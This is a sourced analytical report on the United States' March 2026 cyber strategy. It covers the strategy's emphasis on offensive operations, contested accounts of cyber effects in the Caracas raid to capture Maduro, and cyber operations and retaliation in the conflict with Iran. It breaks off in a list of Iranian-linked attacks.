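# The US Cyber Strategy of March 2026 and Its Emphasis on Offensive Operations

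## What the strategy says and where it came from

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026) is the national cybersecurity strategy of the United States. The administration released the seven-page document on 6 March 2026. A government uses such a strategy to tell its agencies, companies, allies and opponents how it plans to protect the country's computer systems and what it is prepared to do to the systems of others. The strategy does not itself create legal powers or provide funding, which come from Congress and presidential orders, so its effect depends on how far officials act on it.

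In the strategy, the White House promises to deploy the "full suite" of American defensive and offensive cyber operations, to respond to attacks with measures both inside and outside cyberspace, and to remove cybersecurity regulations that it considers burdensome. *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, interprets the promise to respond outside cyberspace as a sign that the government would combine hacking with diplomatic, economic, law-enforcement and even military tools. The administration cited the seizure of $15 billion from online scammers, an operation against Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro as examples of what American cyber operators can do.

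Every administration since Bill Clinton's has issued some kind of cyber strategy, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies noted in *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), a set of expert reactions published by RUSI, a British defense think tank. The March 2026 strategy is unusually short, with only five pages of text, and much of the argument about what it means comes from that brevity.

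### Terms

An offensive cyber operation means entering or acting on someone else's computer systems without permission to disrupt, damage or manipulate them. Cyber espionage means entering systems without permission to collect information secretly. In both cases, an intruder finds a flaw or steals a password, gets in, and secures a way to come back. A spy then copies files, while an attacker shuts something down or alters it. An engineer who discovers an intruder in a power company's network often cannot tell whether the purpose is espionage or attack, and a government that broke in to spy may be able to use the same access for sabotage later.

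Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyberattack and for whom. It is slow and often uncertain because attackers route attacks through computers in other countries, and governments use contractors or tolerate useful criminals.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attackers that they would lose more than they gained. It depends heavily on attribution, because attackers have to expect the victim to identify the right culprit and respond hard enough to outweigh the gain. Creating that expectation is harder in cyberspace than between nuclear powers. Most hostile cyber activity also consists of separate acts, each too small to justify a severe response.

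Two ideas entered American policy in 2018 out of dissatisfaction with deterrence. Defend forward is the US military policy of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source abroad. Persistent engagement is the doctrine that security comes from constantly contesting opponents in cyberspace, without relying on threats of punishment. A military team following these ideas would look for the foreign servers hackers work from, study the tools there, and disable or expose those tools before anyone used them against an American target. Deterring the hackers is secondary, since they lose time and equipment either way.

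### Who does what

Five bodies do most of the work, and the White House mentions none of them in the strategy.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, wrote the strategy. Congress established ONCD in 2021 to advise the president on cyber policy and strategy, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. The office coordinates other agencies and runs no hacking operations itself. Sean Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee executive, led it from August 2025 until November 2026.

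Cyber Command is the military command that conducts offensive and defensive cyber operations. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence from communications and computer networks and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. General Joshua Rudd heads both, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections*.

The FBI investigates foreign and criminal hackers and works through warrants, arrests and seizures. Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026) reports that it also has a program of remote tools for collecting evidence and disrupting systems, which agents may use with a court's authorization when ordinary methods are not enough. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a purely defensive role. It helps to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as power,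 water, hospitals, banking and telecommunications whose failure would endanger the public or the economy.

### The six pillars

The body of the strategy consists of six "policy pillars", each a paragraph or two long.

The strategy sets out its offensive program under **Shape Adversary Behavior**. The administration promises to use offensive operations, defeat hackers before they get into American networks, wear down their capacity, uproot criminal infrastructure, and deny criminals places to hide or cash out. It wants allies to bear a fair share of the cost. It does not explain what would trigger an American operation, who would approve one, or what legal limits would apply.

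Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber strategy who also wrote for RUSI, found two different theories in this pillar. The title implies coercion, in which opponents change course because they fear the consequences. Much of the text beneath it describes plain force, used to "detect, confront, and defeat" opponents regardless of what they think, which is closer to persistent engagement. The distinction affects how to judge the policy. A steady flow of attacks would mean that coercion had failed, but disruption could still be working if those attacks took more of the attacker's resources and achieved less. The White House gives no measure for either. The strategy uses the verb "deter" only once, in reference to AI tools on federal networks.

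The same pillar contains the strategy's most disputed sentence, a promise to "unleash the private sector" with incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks. Many readers took this as an invitation to hack back, which means that a private victim or company breaks into an attacker's systems on its own authority. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested a narrower reading, that the White House may simply want more of the help cloud and telecommunications companies already give the Justice Department in taking down criminal infrastructure. The wording supports either reading, and the government did not clarify which it meant until August 2026, when it issued a presidential memorandum on vetted companies under federal control.

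**Promote Common Sense Regulation** commits the government to streamlining cyber and data rules, reducing the cost of compliance, addressing liability, and emphasizing Americans' right to privacy. It does not identify any rule to repeal. Lewis pointed out that it does not even mention the Pentagon's certification program for contractors, which smaller companies resent. Cairncross explained the reasoning more clearly in a talk three days after the release. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump's Cyber Strategy Prioritizes Protection Against 'Foreign Adversaries'* (2026) reports him saying that the government did not want to hand industry a "compliance checklist" and then shift the blame.

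**Modernize and Secure Federal Government Networks** is the most technical of the six pillars. The administration promises post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers), zero-trust architecture (systems that check every user and device at each request, even inside the network), a move to cloud computing, constant hunting for intruders, AI-powered defenses and faster purchasing. The pillar sets no dates for any of these. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research arm of Congress, noted in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) that the administration had itself rescinded some of the Biden administration's measures toward the same ends.

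**Secure Critical Infrastructure** covers the energy grid, finance, telecommunications, data centers, water utilities and hospitals. The government will identify and harden the most important systems, move away from suppliers tied to adversaries, keep intruders out, and make sure operators can recover quickly when one gets in. State and local authorities are to complement the national effort, not replace it. Private companies and local utilities own most of these systems, but the White House proposes neither mandatory standards nor funds to get them to invest in security.

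**Sustain Superiority in Critical and Emerging Technologies** mixes security with industrial policy. It includes promises to secure the data centers and models behind American AI, support the security of cryptocurrencies, and expose foreign AI platforms that censor or mislead their users. The administration also says it will rapidly adopt agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, for network defense "and disruption". The word "disruption" extends the pledge beyond defense, but the White House does not say how far. Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at RUSI, thought that without plans or a division of responsibilities, the technology promises amounted to a wish list.

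**Build Talent and Capacity** describes the cyber workforce as a strategic asset and promises a pipeline from schools, companies and the military into cyber jobs. The White House sets no hiring target or budget, and does not mention the federal cyber staff who had left since January 2025.

None of the six pillars names a foreign adversary. Iran appears only as the site of a past American success. The Cipher Brief's *Trump's Cyber Strategy Is a Strong Playbook*, an otherwise friendly opinion piece, objected that a government cannot shape an adversary's behavior without identifying the adversary, and that Russia and China are the obvious candidates. The objection has some merit, since deterrence requires the other side to know that the warning is meant for them. Cairncross's remarks on 9 March suggest a possible answer, which is to define the target by conduct. He listed espionage by states,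 "squatting" in critical infrastructure, ransomware and scam centers, and said that each had to meet a consequence. Such a list still does not tell Beijing or Moscow what the consequence is. The FBI was more explicit about adversaries in September, when it announced that its teams were writing separate strategies, most of them classified, for Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Releases New Cyber Strategy*.

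The document also assigns no tasks to agencies and includes no budget or deadlines. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called it "impressively underachieving" and said it lacked even a basic blueprint, as quoted in Defense One's *Trump's new cyber strategy calls for tougher responses to threats* (2026). But Conrad Prince, a British cyber adviser writing for RUSI, found it punchier than the United Kingdom's 130-page strategy, with a clearer sense of priority. Lewis agreed that brevity need not be a fault, because earlier administrations had been keener to write long strategies than to carry them out. A long strategy that assigns tasks, however, at least lets outsiders check which ones the government has done.

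### The strategies of 2018 and 2023

Donald Trump's first administration had already turned toward offense in its own strategy, published in September 2018. The White House's *National Cyber Strategy of the United States of America* (2018) named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as states that use cyberspace to challenge the United States. It stated that all instruments of national power were available against malicious cyber activity, including military force, "both kinetic and cyber". It also announced that the government would stop treating cyberspace as a separate category of policy. The 2026 strategy therefore repeats a promise to respond outside cyberspace that was official policy more than seven years earlier.

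Besides making those threats, the older document based responsible state behavior on international law and voluntary peacetime norms. It assigned attribution to the intelligence agencies and promised a Cyber Deterrence Initiative, a coalition of like-minded states that would share intelligence, back each other's accusations and impose consequences together. It also directed the National Security Council staff to work out a resource plan with the budget office. The 2026 text mentions allies mainly as partners who should pay their share, covers norms in half a sentence, and does not mention international law.

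A less visible change in 2018 probably mattered more for operations. Secret presidential directives determine who may approve an offensive cyber operation. Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20, signed in 2012, required several departments to review proposed operations and the president to approve any that were likely to have significant consequences. In August 2018 Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, by the law firm Wiley, says the memorandum delegated the defense secretary's authority under Title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces, so that Cyber Command could act with more agility. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* says the Pentagon and Cyber Command could begin operations without first getting approval from the White House.

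Suppose Cyber Command finds a server that a foreign group is using to prepare intrusions. Under the Obama rules, diplomats could object that the server was in a friendly country, an intelligence agency could object that it was secretly using the server to watch the group, and the dispute might go to the president. Under delegated authority, the military can settle far more of this itself, and faster, but fewer people outside the military can weigh in before the operation begins. The Biden administration thought this arrangement unusual enough to open an interagency review of it.

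The 2026 strategy does not change these rules. The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress had already authorized the military to engage hostile states and Mexican criminal organizations in cyberspace, and that it was unclear whether the administration would ask for more authority. The main rules and legal authorities for a more aggressive policy predated the strategy.

Joe Biden's 2023 strategy, by contrast, was based on the idea that the market rewards companies for selling insecure software and leaves customers to bear the damage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the remedy was regulation: mandatory security standards for critical infrastructure and government contractors, legal liability for companies that sell insecure software, stronger privacy laws, and a duty on cloud providers to check who their customers are. The strategy also included offense, with one pillar calling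 for the use of all instruments of national power to disrupt and dismantle hostile actors, including through campaigns against their infrastructure. Lewis judged that the administration had barely begun to act on the regulatory proposals by 2024.

| | 2018 (Trump) | 2023 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 40 pages | 39 pages | 7 pages |
| Adversaries named | Russia, China, Iran, North Korea | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | None |
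| Action against attackers | All instruments, including military force | All instruments, with disruption campaigns | Full suite of cyber operations, plus responses outside cyberspace |
| Rules for companies | Mostly cooperation and incentives | Mandatory standards and software liability | Fewer and simpler rules |
| Companies' part against attackers | Exchange threat information with government | Collaborate with government | Incentives to "identify and disrupt" networks |

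### How much is new

The White House contrasts itself with "other Administrations" that it says made only minor changes. This is in some tension with its claim that the strategy continues what Trump had already been doing.

The Congressional Research Service found that each of the six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. It traced the pillar on adversaries to the "layered cyber deterrence" of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, and the attention to supply chains to Trump's first term. The pillars on technology and workforce have counterparts under Biden. However, it mostly compares subject matter. On regulation, it cites as precedent the Biden administration's request for public comments on the regulatory burden. But that administration also wanted to impose new mandatory standards, while the present one wants to remove rules, so the 2026 pillar is close to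 a reversal in substance.

Lewis and Lonergan, both writing in the RUSI collection, disagree about how new the strategy's emphasis on offense is. Lewis calls the priority on pre-emptive disruption "a major departure from earlier strategies" and an attempt to make up for the limits of deterrence. Lonergan dates the shift to 2018, with "defend forward" and "persistent engagement", and notes that Biden's defense cyber strategy kept both. She sees the new strategy as part of a growing consensus in Washington that the United States should worry less about escalation in cyberspace.

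Lonergan has the stronger case on authority and doctrine, since the idea of striking first at the source, the list of military responses and the delegation to Cyber Command all date from 2018. But Lewis is also describing a real change in proportion. Earlier strategies treated disruption as one tool among several, alongside coalitions, norms or regulation. The 2026 strategy omits most of the material on those other tools, so offense takes up far more of what remains. A change of emphasis can alter what officials feel free to do even when the rules stay the same, but the text alone cannot show whether it has.

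The strategy's clearest novelty is its suggestion that private firms might take part in offensive operations. Lonergan, who otherwise stresses continuity, saw this as a significant shift. The Congressional Research Service read the passage as meaning that companies would engage hackers directly and independently. It asked how the government would vet the companies, who would approve their targets, what tools they could use and who would be liable if something went wrong.

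### From draft to orders

On 12 December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) reported that industry officials and outside experts had viewed a draft of the strategy. According to the article, the strategy would announce a plan to enlist companies against criminal and state-sponsored hackers, and ONCD would probably release it "in the coming weeks". It came out twelve weeks later. By then American forces had captured Maduro and a war with Iran had begun, which made its language about offensive power more immediate than it would have been in December. The published strategy reduced the plan to enlist companies to one sentence about incentives and another about a "new level of relationship" with the private sector.

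Cairncross had said that an action plan would accompany the strategy. Five days after the strategy's release, the Congressional Research Service reported that the plan had apparently not come out. The strategy refers only to unspecified "follow-on policy vehicles". MeriTalk's *Cairncross Highlights Next Steps for National Cyber Strategy* reports that on 9 March he described pilot programs in individual states (water systems in Texas, the beef industry in South Dakota, rural hospitals), a Cyber Academy to connect existing federal training, and a cell of several agencies to pursue cybercriminals. In April he told an audience in Washington that Trump would sign more cybersecurity orders "relatively soon", according to Capelouto's *White House cyber director says more digital executive orders coming 'soon'* (2026).

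There is no public sign that the action plan had appeared by early December 2026. The best evidence is a White House release of 20 November, *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026), whose text Tulsa Today carried as *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026). The release lists thirteen of the administration's achievements in cybersecurity, some as modest as sanctions on individual hosting companies, but no action plan for the strategy. It does mention a plan to dismantle criminal networks and scam centers, but that plan comes from a separate order on cybercrime and covers only criminal groups. An internal or classified action plan may exist. By comparison, the Biden administration published an implementation plan four months after its 2023 strategy, with a responsible agency and a deadline for each task.

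In place of a single plan, the government has issued a series of separate measures. The president's own include:

- **Executive Order 14390 (6 March 2026).** Trump ordered a campaign against foreign cybercrime and fraud on the day of the strategy's release.
- **National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (12 June).** Trump replaced rules from 1990 and 2022 on the security of military and intelligence systems and expanded the NSA's authority, as reported in HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026).
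- **The August 2026 memorandum (12 August).** Trump created a program for vetted companies to hack foreign criminal groups under federal control.
- **An executive order on AI.** Cairncross's office had a part in it, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*.

The November release also credits the administration with requiring high-value federal systems to adopt post-quantum cryptography by 2030 and with laws that fund CISA and authorize Cyber Command operations. The 2030 deadline is one of the dates missing from the strategy.

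Agencies have also written their own strategies. The FBI published its first unclassified cyber strategy on 9 September, and Mondaq describes it as putting the March document into operation. CISA followed on 26 October with a plan running to 2030, which Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out 'Aggressive, Anticipatory' Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) also presents as a way of carrying out White House policy. The plan requires the agency to produce an approach to implementation and measurement within 180 days, by late April 2027, and a progress report within a year. Less is public about the military's strategy, although military operations matter most to the promise of offensive action. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 2 September that officials had previewed a Pentagon strategy emphasizing offensive operations.

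Responsibility for the effort is now shifting. Geller (2026) reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Cairncross left in November after clashing with other officials over AI security. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him, but she cannot run the office until the Senate confirms her. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is acting national cyber director in the meantime. The White House also plans to fold ONCD into a new structure under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, but has given no completion date.

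## Venezuela: cyber operations in the capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, American special operations forces flew into Caracas, seized Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to New York to face criminal charges. The military called the raid Operation Absolute Resolve. In its cyber strategy two months later, the White House credited American cyber operators with helping to leave adversaries "blind and uncomprehending" that night. Parts of Caracas lost electricity during the raid, and much of the operation's reputation as a hacking success depends on what caused the outage.

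### The night of the raid

Trump and his senior officials gave the fullest official account at a press conference a few hours later, transcribed in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said intelligence agencies had spent months learning where Maduro lived and how he moved. Special forces practiced on a replica of his home while the CIA prepared for the operation in Venezuela, according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026). The force was ready by early December and then waited for the right conditions, including the weather.

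Trump gave the order at 10:46 pm Washington time on 2 January, and more than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases. The helicopters carrying the assault force crossed the sea at 100 feet. As they neared the coast, Caine said, Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies began "layering different effects" to create a pathway for them. Closer to Caracas, American aircraft dismantled and disabled air defenses with weapons. The helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 2:01 am local time and came under fire. One was hit but kept flying. By 4:29 am the force was back over the water with its prisoners.

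Caine did not mention the power cut, but Trump said that most of the city's lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have", which he did not explain. Three weeks later he told the New York Post that a secret weapon, "the discombobulator", had made Venezuelan equipment "not work", as Fortune (2026) reported. He said the defenders had pressed buttons and nothing happened, which could describe hacking, jamming or something else.

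### What officials have confirmed

Cyber Command took part in the raid. Its commander, General Rudd, told senators in April that the raid was a prime example of cyber operations and physical force working together, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026). At the same hearing, Senator Jack Reed said the committee had received a closed briefing on the cyber activities involved. The Pentagon told reporters it had nothing to provide because of operational security, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Overwatch’ from space, cyber ops foundational to Maduro mission* (2026).

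The most specific confirmation came in September, eight months after the raid, when Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency's cyber operations had built the "flawless intelligence picture" that let special forces find Maduro and seize him within four minutes of landing. Matishak (2026), in *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*, called this the most public acknowledgement to date of the role of digital resources in one of the administration's major military operations. Otto (2026), in *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*, noted that Ellis did not explain how the CIA had located Maduro or checked the information. Still, in Ellis's account, cyber operators played a decisive part in the raid through espionage, which did not require them to disrupt anything.

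None of these officials said that hackers had turned off the lights.

### What caused the power cut

The claim that a cyberattack cut the power comes from unnamed sources. On the day of the raid, people briefed on the operation said that a cyber operation had temporarily shut down power, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026). US officials later told The New York Times that cyberattacks had caused the outages and disrupted air defense radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Some outlets then presented the cyberattack as fact. Newsmax's *Venezuela Strikes Show Power of US Cyber Warfare* (2026) reported that Trump and Caine had admitted to a cyberattack on the power supply, though neither had. Fortune (2026) reported that bombed towers and severed lines had not caused the blackout.

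Photographs and videos from Caracas make it hard to maintain that a cyberattack alone caused the outages. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) collected evidence of serious damage at three electrical substations: Panamericana, Escuela Militar and one inside Fuerte Tiuna, a military base. The images showed wrecked equipment, leaking oil and what looked like large-caliber bullet holes. Grid operators and military experts who reviewed them agreed that this damage alone could have caused the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs a power-system security firm, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need a cyberattack.

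Other specialists saw signs of hacking. In Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), Gary Barlet, a former Air Force cyber officer, noted that the lights went out at once, without the flickering of an ordinary grid failure, and that several substations had power again within two hours. He argued that bombed equipment would not recover that fast. But experts who spoke to CyberScoop thought that an outage of a couple of hours was consistent with physical damage, and that one caused purely by a cyberattack would have lasted only minutes. The length of the outage therefore does little to settle what caused it.

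Accounts differ on the extent and length of the power outage. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer with colleagues in the country, told CyberScoop that very few areas lost power, and that it returned within minutes in some and after a couple of hours in others. Corpoelec, the state power company, described a longer disruption. Its statement of 4 January, published by Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts, listed five areas where service had been restored and more than forty districts, housing estates and neighborhoods still without power. Corpoelec had a motive to stress the damage, but it also named the substations and transmission lines involved, and Airwars matched two of the damaged sites to exact locations.

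Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who studies cybersecurity, suggested that hackers might have switched off some equipment first so that more missiles got through, and that the missiles then did the lasting damage. That sequence would fit both patterns. J. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a spy or a Venezuelan accomplice could also have flipped switches by hand. Louise Marie Hurel's *Layered Ambiguity* (RUSI, 2026) adds graphite bombs, which are designed to disable electrical grids, as another possible cause, but cites no evidence that American aircraft dropped any.

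A combined cyber and physical attack on the grid is plausible, but the physical damage explains the long outages well, and the evidence for a cyberattack comes mostly from anonymous officials.

### Air defenses and communications

The cyber contribution to the attack on air defenses is even harder to isolate. "We don't really know what cyber did," Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Fox News. Caine confirmed that aircraft had used weapons against the defenses, and he listed EA-18s, which can jam radar, among the aircraft involved. Unnamed officials also credited cyberattacks. A radar operator with a useless screen might not know which of these was responsible. Some of the equipment may already have been faulty, since Hurel found the condition of Venezuela's Russian and Chinese systems unclear.

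Internet service also failed in parts of Caracas. The monitoring group NetBlocks found that these losses matched the power cuts, according to IT-Online's *Cyberattack probably took out Caracas power* (2026). Since routers and phone masts need electricity, the internet outage alone does not indicate a separate attack on communications. Such an attack would still have made military sense. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told Axios that he would have gone after the defenders' "eyes, ears, lines of communication" rather than the power supply.

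"Blind and uncomprehending" is an exaggeration. Caine said that the force had kept the element of surprise until late in its approach, which suggests that the defenders' view was badly impaired. But at the same press conference, Trump said the defenders were waiting in a "ready position" and that there had been a lot of gunfire.

### Civilian effects and the legal objection

The Panamericana substation supplied residential districts and the area around the military academy, so cutting its power was bound to affect civilians. Airwars reported no civilian harm from the strikes on the substations. The risk was still considerable, because Venezuela gets 70 to 80 percent of its electricity from a single dam and has neglected its grid for years. Hurel cites reports of 26 deaths during a national blackout in 2019, when hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running. Maduro blamed that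 blackout on an American cyberattack, but most experts attributed it to decay and a fire on the transmission lines. Hurel argues that a decrepit grid is easier to break into, but that the effects of an attack are also harder to contain, because one failure can set off others the attacker did not intend.

Corpoelec accused the United States of intentionally depriving the population of essential services, in violation of the Geneva Conventions and their first Additional Protocol. These treaties are part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and allows a military to attack an electrical facility if the facility contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. Attacking a substation inside a military base is easier to justify than attacking one that also serves dozens of neighborhoods.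 Lawyers disagree about whether a cyber operation that switches off equipment without damaging it counts as an "attack" under these rules.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the raid "largely a law enforcement function", meaning the arrest of two indicted fugitives with military support. That description does not explain what entitled US forces to cut off civilians' electricity.

### Why access is slow to gain and easy to lose

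Montgomery estimated that planners had needed months to find the cyber targets for the raid but only days to prepare the physical ones. Once intruders are inside the network, they have to work out what each system does, which switches control which lines, and what else will lose power if they open a switch. Earl Shockley, a former grid engineer, told CyberScoop that such monitoring also reveals a grid's single points of failure. Cyber espionage may therefore have helped to cause the blackout by showing the pilots where to shoot, even if bullets did all the damage.

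The access also has to last until the commander needs it. The force that raided Caracas waited about a month after it was ready. If hackers had hidden access to the grid during that time, a software update, a replaced controller or an alert engineer could have ended that access even if no one in Caracas knew a raid was coming.

Attackers who use their access to a network often reveal it. When the power fails for no visible reason, engineers look for the cause, disconnect the affected machines and change the passwords. If the attackers relied on a flaw in a common product, other countries can fix it too. Hurel points out that a large cyberattack on Venezuela would have risked exposing access that was more valuable for watching the country afterwards, when Maduro's vice president was running the government and Washington was pressing for oil. Talking about an operation carries a similar risk.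 Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund told Newsmax that adversaries have intelligence services dedicated to working out what American cyber forces can do.

The effects are usually temporary because most attacks of this kind change the instructions sent to machinery without damaging it. If hackers open a circuit breaker remotely, a technician may be able to drive to the substation and close it by hand. Exceptions such as Stuxnet, the US-Israeli operation that physically damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, take far more work. A short outage can be enough for a raid that lasts a few hours, and it spares residents a long wait for repairs.

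### Does the raid show that offense can stop hackers?

In Caracas, any cyber effects had to work for only a few hours, at a time the United States chose, against fixed equipment that belonged to one government. If they failed, pilots could shoot at the same equipment, and soldiers carried out the capture itself. A stand-alone cyber operation against hackers has no assault force behind it. Its targets can rent new servers and rebuild their tools, so disruption does them little harm unless it continues. Such an operation succeeds only if attacks on American hospitals, companies or power stations become rarer or less damaging over the following months.

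The Pentagon treats supporting military operations as a different job from disrupting adversaries in cyberspace. Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, told the Senate committee in April that her priorities included integrating cyber into other military operations and "proactive, relentless disruption" of adversaries below the level of armed conflict. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that in September she contrasted using cyber against malicious hackers with using it as an integrated tool of warfare. She said cyber had "entered the limelight" in the past year, though the successes that drew this attention were mainly in military operations. Caine described a similar supporting role at the start of the war with Iran, when cyber and space forces disrupted communications and sensors, according to Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers'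 in strikes on Iran* (2026).

The White House nevertheless concludes more broadly in the strategy that the raid and other successes put adversaries "on notice". This deterrence argument has some force, because skill at breaking into foreign networks is useful for both jobs, and opponents have now seen a president approve such operations and boast about them. Miller (2026) noted in *Venezuela strike marks a turning point for cyber warfare* that presidents had rarely even alluded to cyber operations against other countries. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Newsmax that China and Russia should take the disclosure as a stark warning. Frank Cilluffo, who directs a cybersecurity institute, welcomed the strategy's wider approach on similar grounds. Johnson, in *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries*, quoted him as saying that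 the United States had failed to deter its enemies for too long and could now use its offensive tools more thoughtfully to protect infrastructure.

Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* that offense will not substantially reduce the threat from capable states such as China, and that military action abroad gives weaker opponents a reason to retaliate through cyberspace. He also warns that supporting combat may leave Cyber Command with fewer people to pursue hackers.

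The skeptics have the stronger argument about Venezuela. Montgomery called the Caracas grid "an easy cyber target", poorly defended and short of money, so even a proven cyberattack on it would be little evidence of how American hackers would fare against Russia or China. Those governments also cannot tell from the public evidence how much hacking contributed to the night's success. They can see that Trump was willing to use overwhelming force against a weak state, but that is a different threat from the one hackers would need to fear.

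An earlier cyberattack in Venezuela looks more like a stand-alone operation. In December 2025 it took down the website of the state oil company, PDVSA, and reportedly halted oil deliveries, a week after US forces had seized one of the company's tankers. PDVSA blamed the United States, but Hurel found no independent confirmation. Even if the accusation is correct, the attack put pressure on the government's oil income and did not prevent anyone from hacking Americans.

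## Iran: wartime cyber operations, retaliation, and responses outside cyberspace

Iran, unlike Venezuela, has hackers with a long record of attacking American targets. The United States has bombed Iran in two campaigns since June 2025, both with Cyber Command's support. During the second, hackers working for Tehran or on its side attacked American companies, local governments and water plants. These attacks tested whether the White House's warning to adversaries had worked, and gave the White House a reason to use the responses outside cyberspace that it had promised.

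### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

In the strategy, the White House credits American cyber operators with "supporting a globe-spanning operation to obliterate Iran's nuclear infrastructure". The strategy doesn't date the operation, but the description fits Operation Midnight Hammer, the American strikes on the nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan on 21 June 2025. It fits less well with Operation Epic Fury, the joint campaign with Israel that began on 28 February 2026, which was only six days old when the strategy came out and had wider aims. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran* reports that Epic Fury hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, including missile sites and command centers. The campaign also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

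After Midnight Hammer, General Caine named Cyber Command as one of the commands that had supported the bombers but did not describe its part (DefenseScoop, 2025). About eight months later, unnamed officials gave a fuller account, quoted in The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026). They said American operators had disrupted a separate military system connected to the three sites, which helped to stop Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at the aircraft. Breaking into systems inside the fortified sites would have been harder, so the operators used intelligence from the NSA to find an "aim point", a single device on the network, such as a router or server, on which the rest depended.

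Air defenses are vulnerable to this kind of cyberattack because they work as a chain. A radar detects an aircraft, a network carries the information to a command post, and the command post sends an order to a launcher. If one device in the chain fails, an undamaged launcher may not receive a target. Cyber Command confirmed only that it took part. Israeli aircraft had also been bombing Iran's air defenses for more than a week before the American strike, so the fact that the missile batteries did not fire does not show how much the hackers contributed.

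Officials have described the cyber role in Epic Fury even more vaguely. Caine said on 2 March that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers" and had left Iran unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively", according to Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* notes that he also claimed a "continuous layering" of such effects over the first 57 hours. He gave no details of what Cyber Command had done (Breaking Defense, 2026).

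Iran's internet connectivity fell to about 4 percent of its normal level. *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes most of the blackout to the Iranian government, which had already restricted access in January, rather than to a cyberattack. Israel was probably behind some of the visible hacking, including messages urging defection that appeared on news sites and in a religious calendar app.

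Whatever Cyber Command achieved against Iran did not last. Uren (2026) argues in *The Four-Hour Cyber War on Iran* that cyber operations can make a significant difference only briefly once a war starts. Five months after Caine's briefing, Iran was still firing ballistic missiles at American positions in the region.

### Attacks on American networks

American officials, security companies and the hackers themselves have linked a series of attacks in 2026 to Iran. The evidence for these links varies considerably from attack to attack.

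- **Stryker (11 March).** A group called Handala attacked this Michigan medical technology company and boasted of wiping thousands of its devices, The Record reported. Prosecutors said the attack disrupted emergency care in Maryland hospitals, according to Rafati, in *FBI Seizes MOIS Leak Sites After Handala Attack Hit Hospitals*.
- **The director of the FBI (March).** Handala broke into Kash Patel's personal email and cloud accounts after threatening to attack the bureau, as reported by Combs (2026), in *Iran's cyber attack strategy is 'perfect weapon' against US*.
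- **Los Angeles transit (March).** An attack forced parts of the transport system to shut down. Shafaq News' *US indicts 17 Iranians over global cyber campaign* reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli company, blamed Iranian hackers and said they had stolen at least 700 gigabytes of data.
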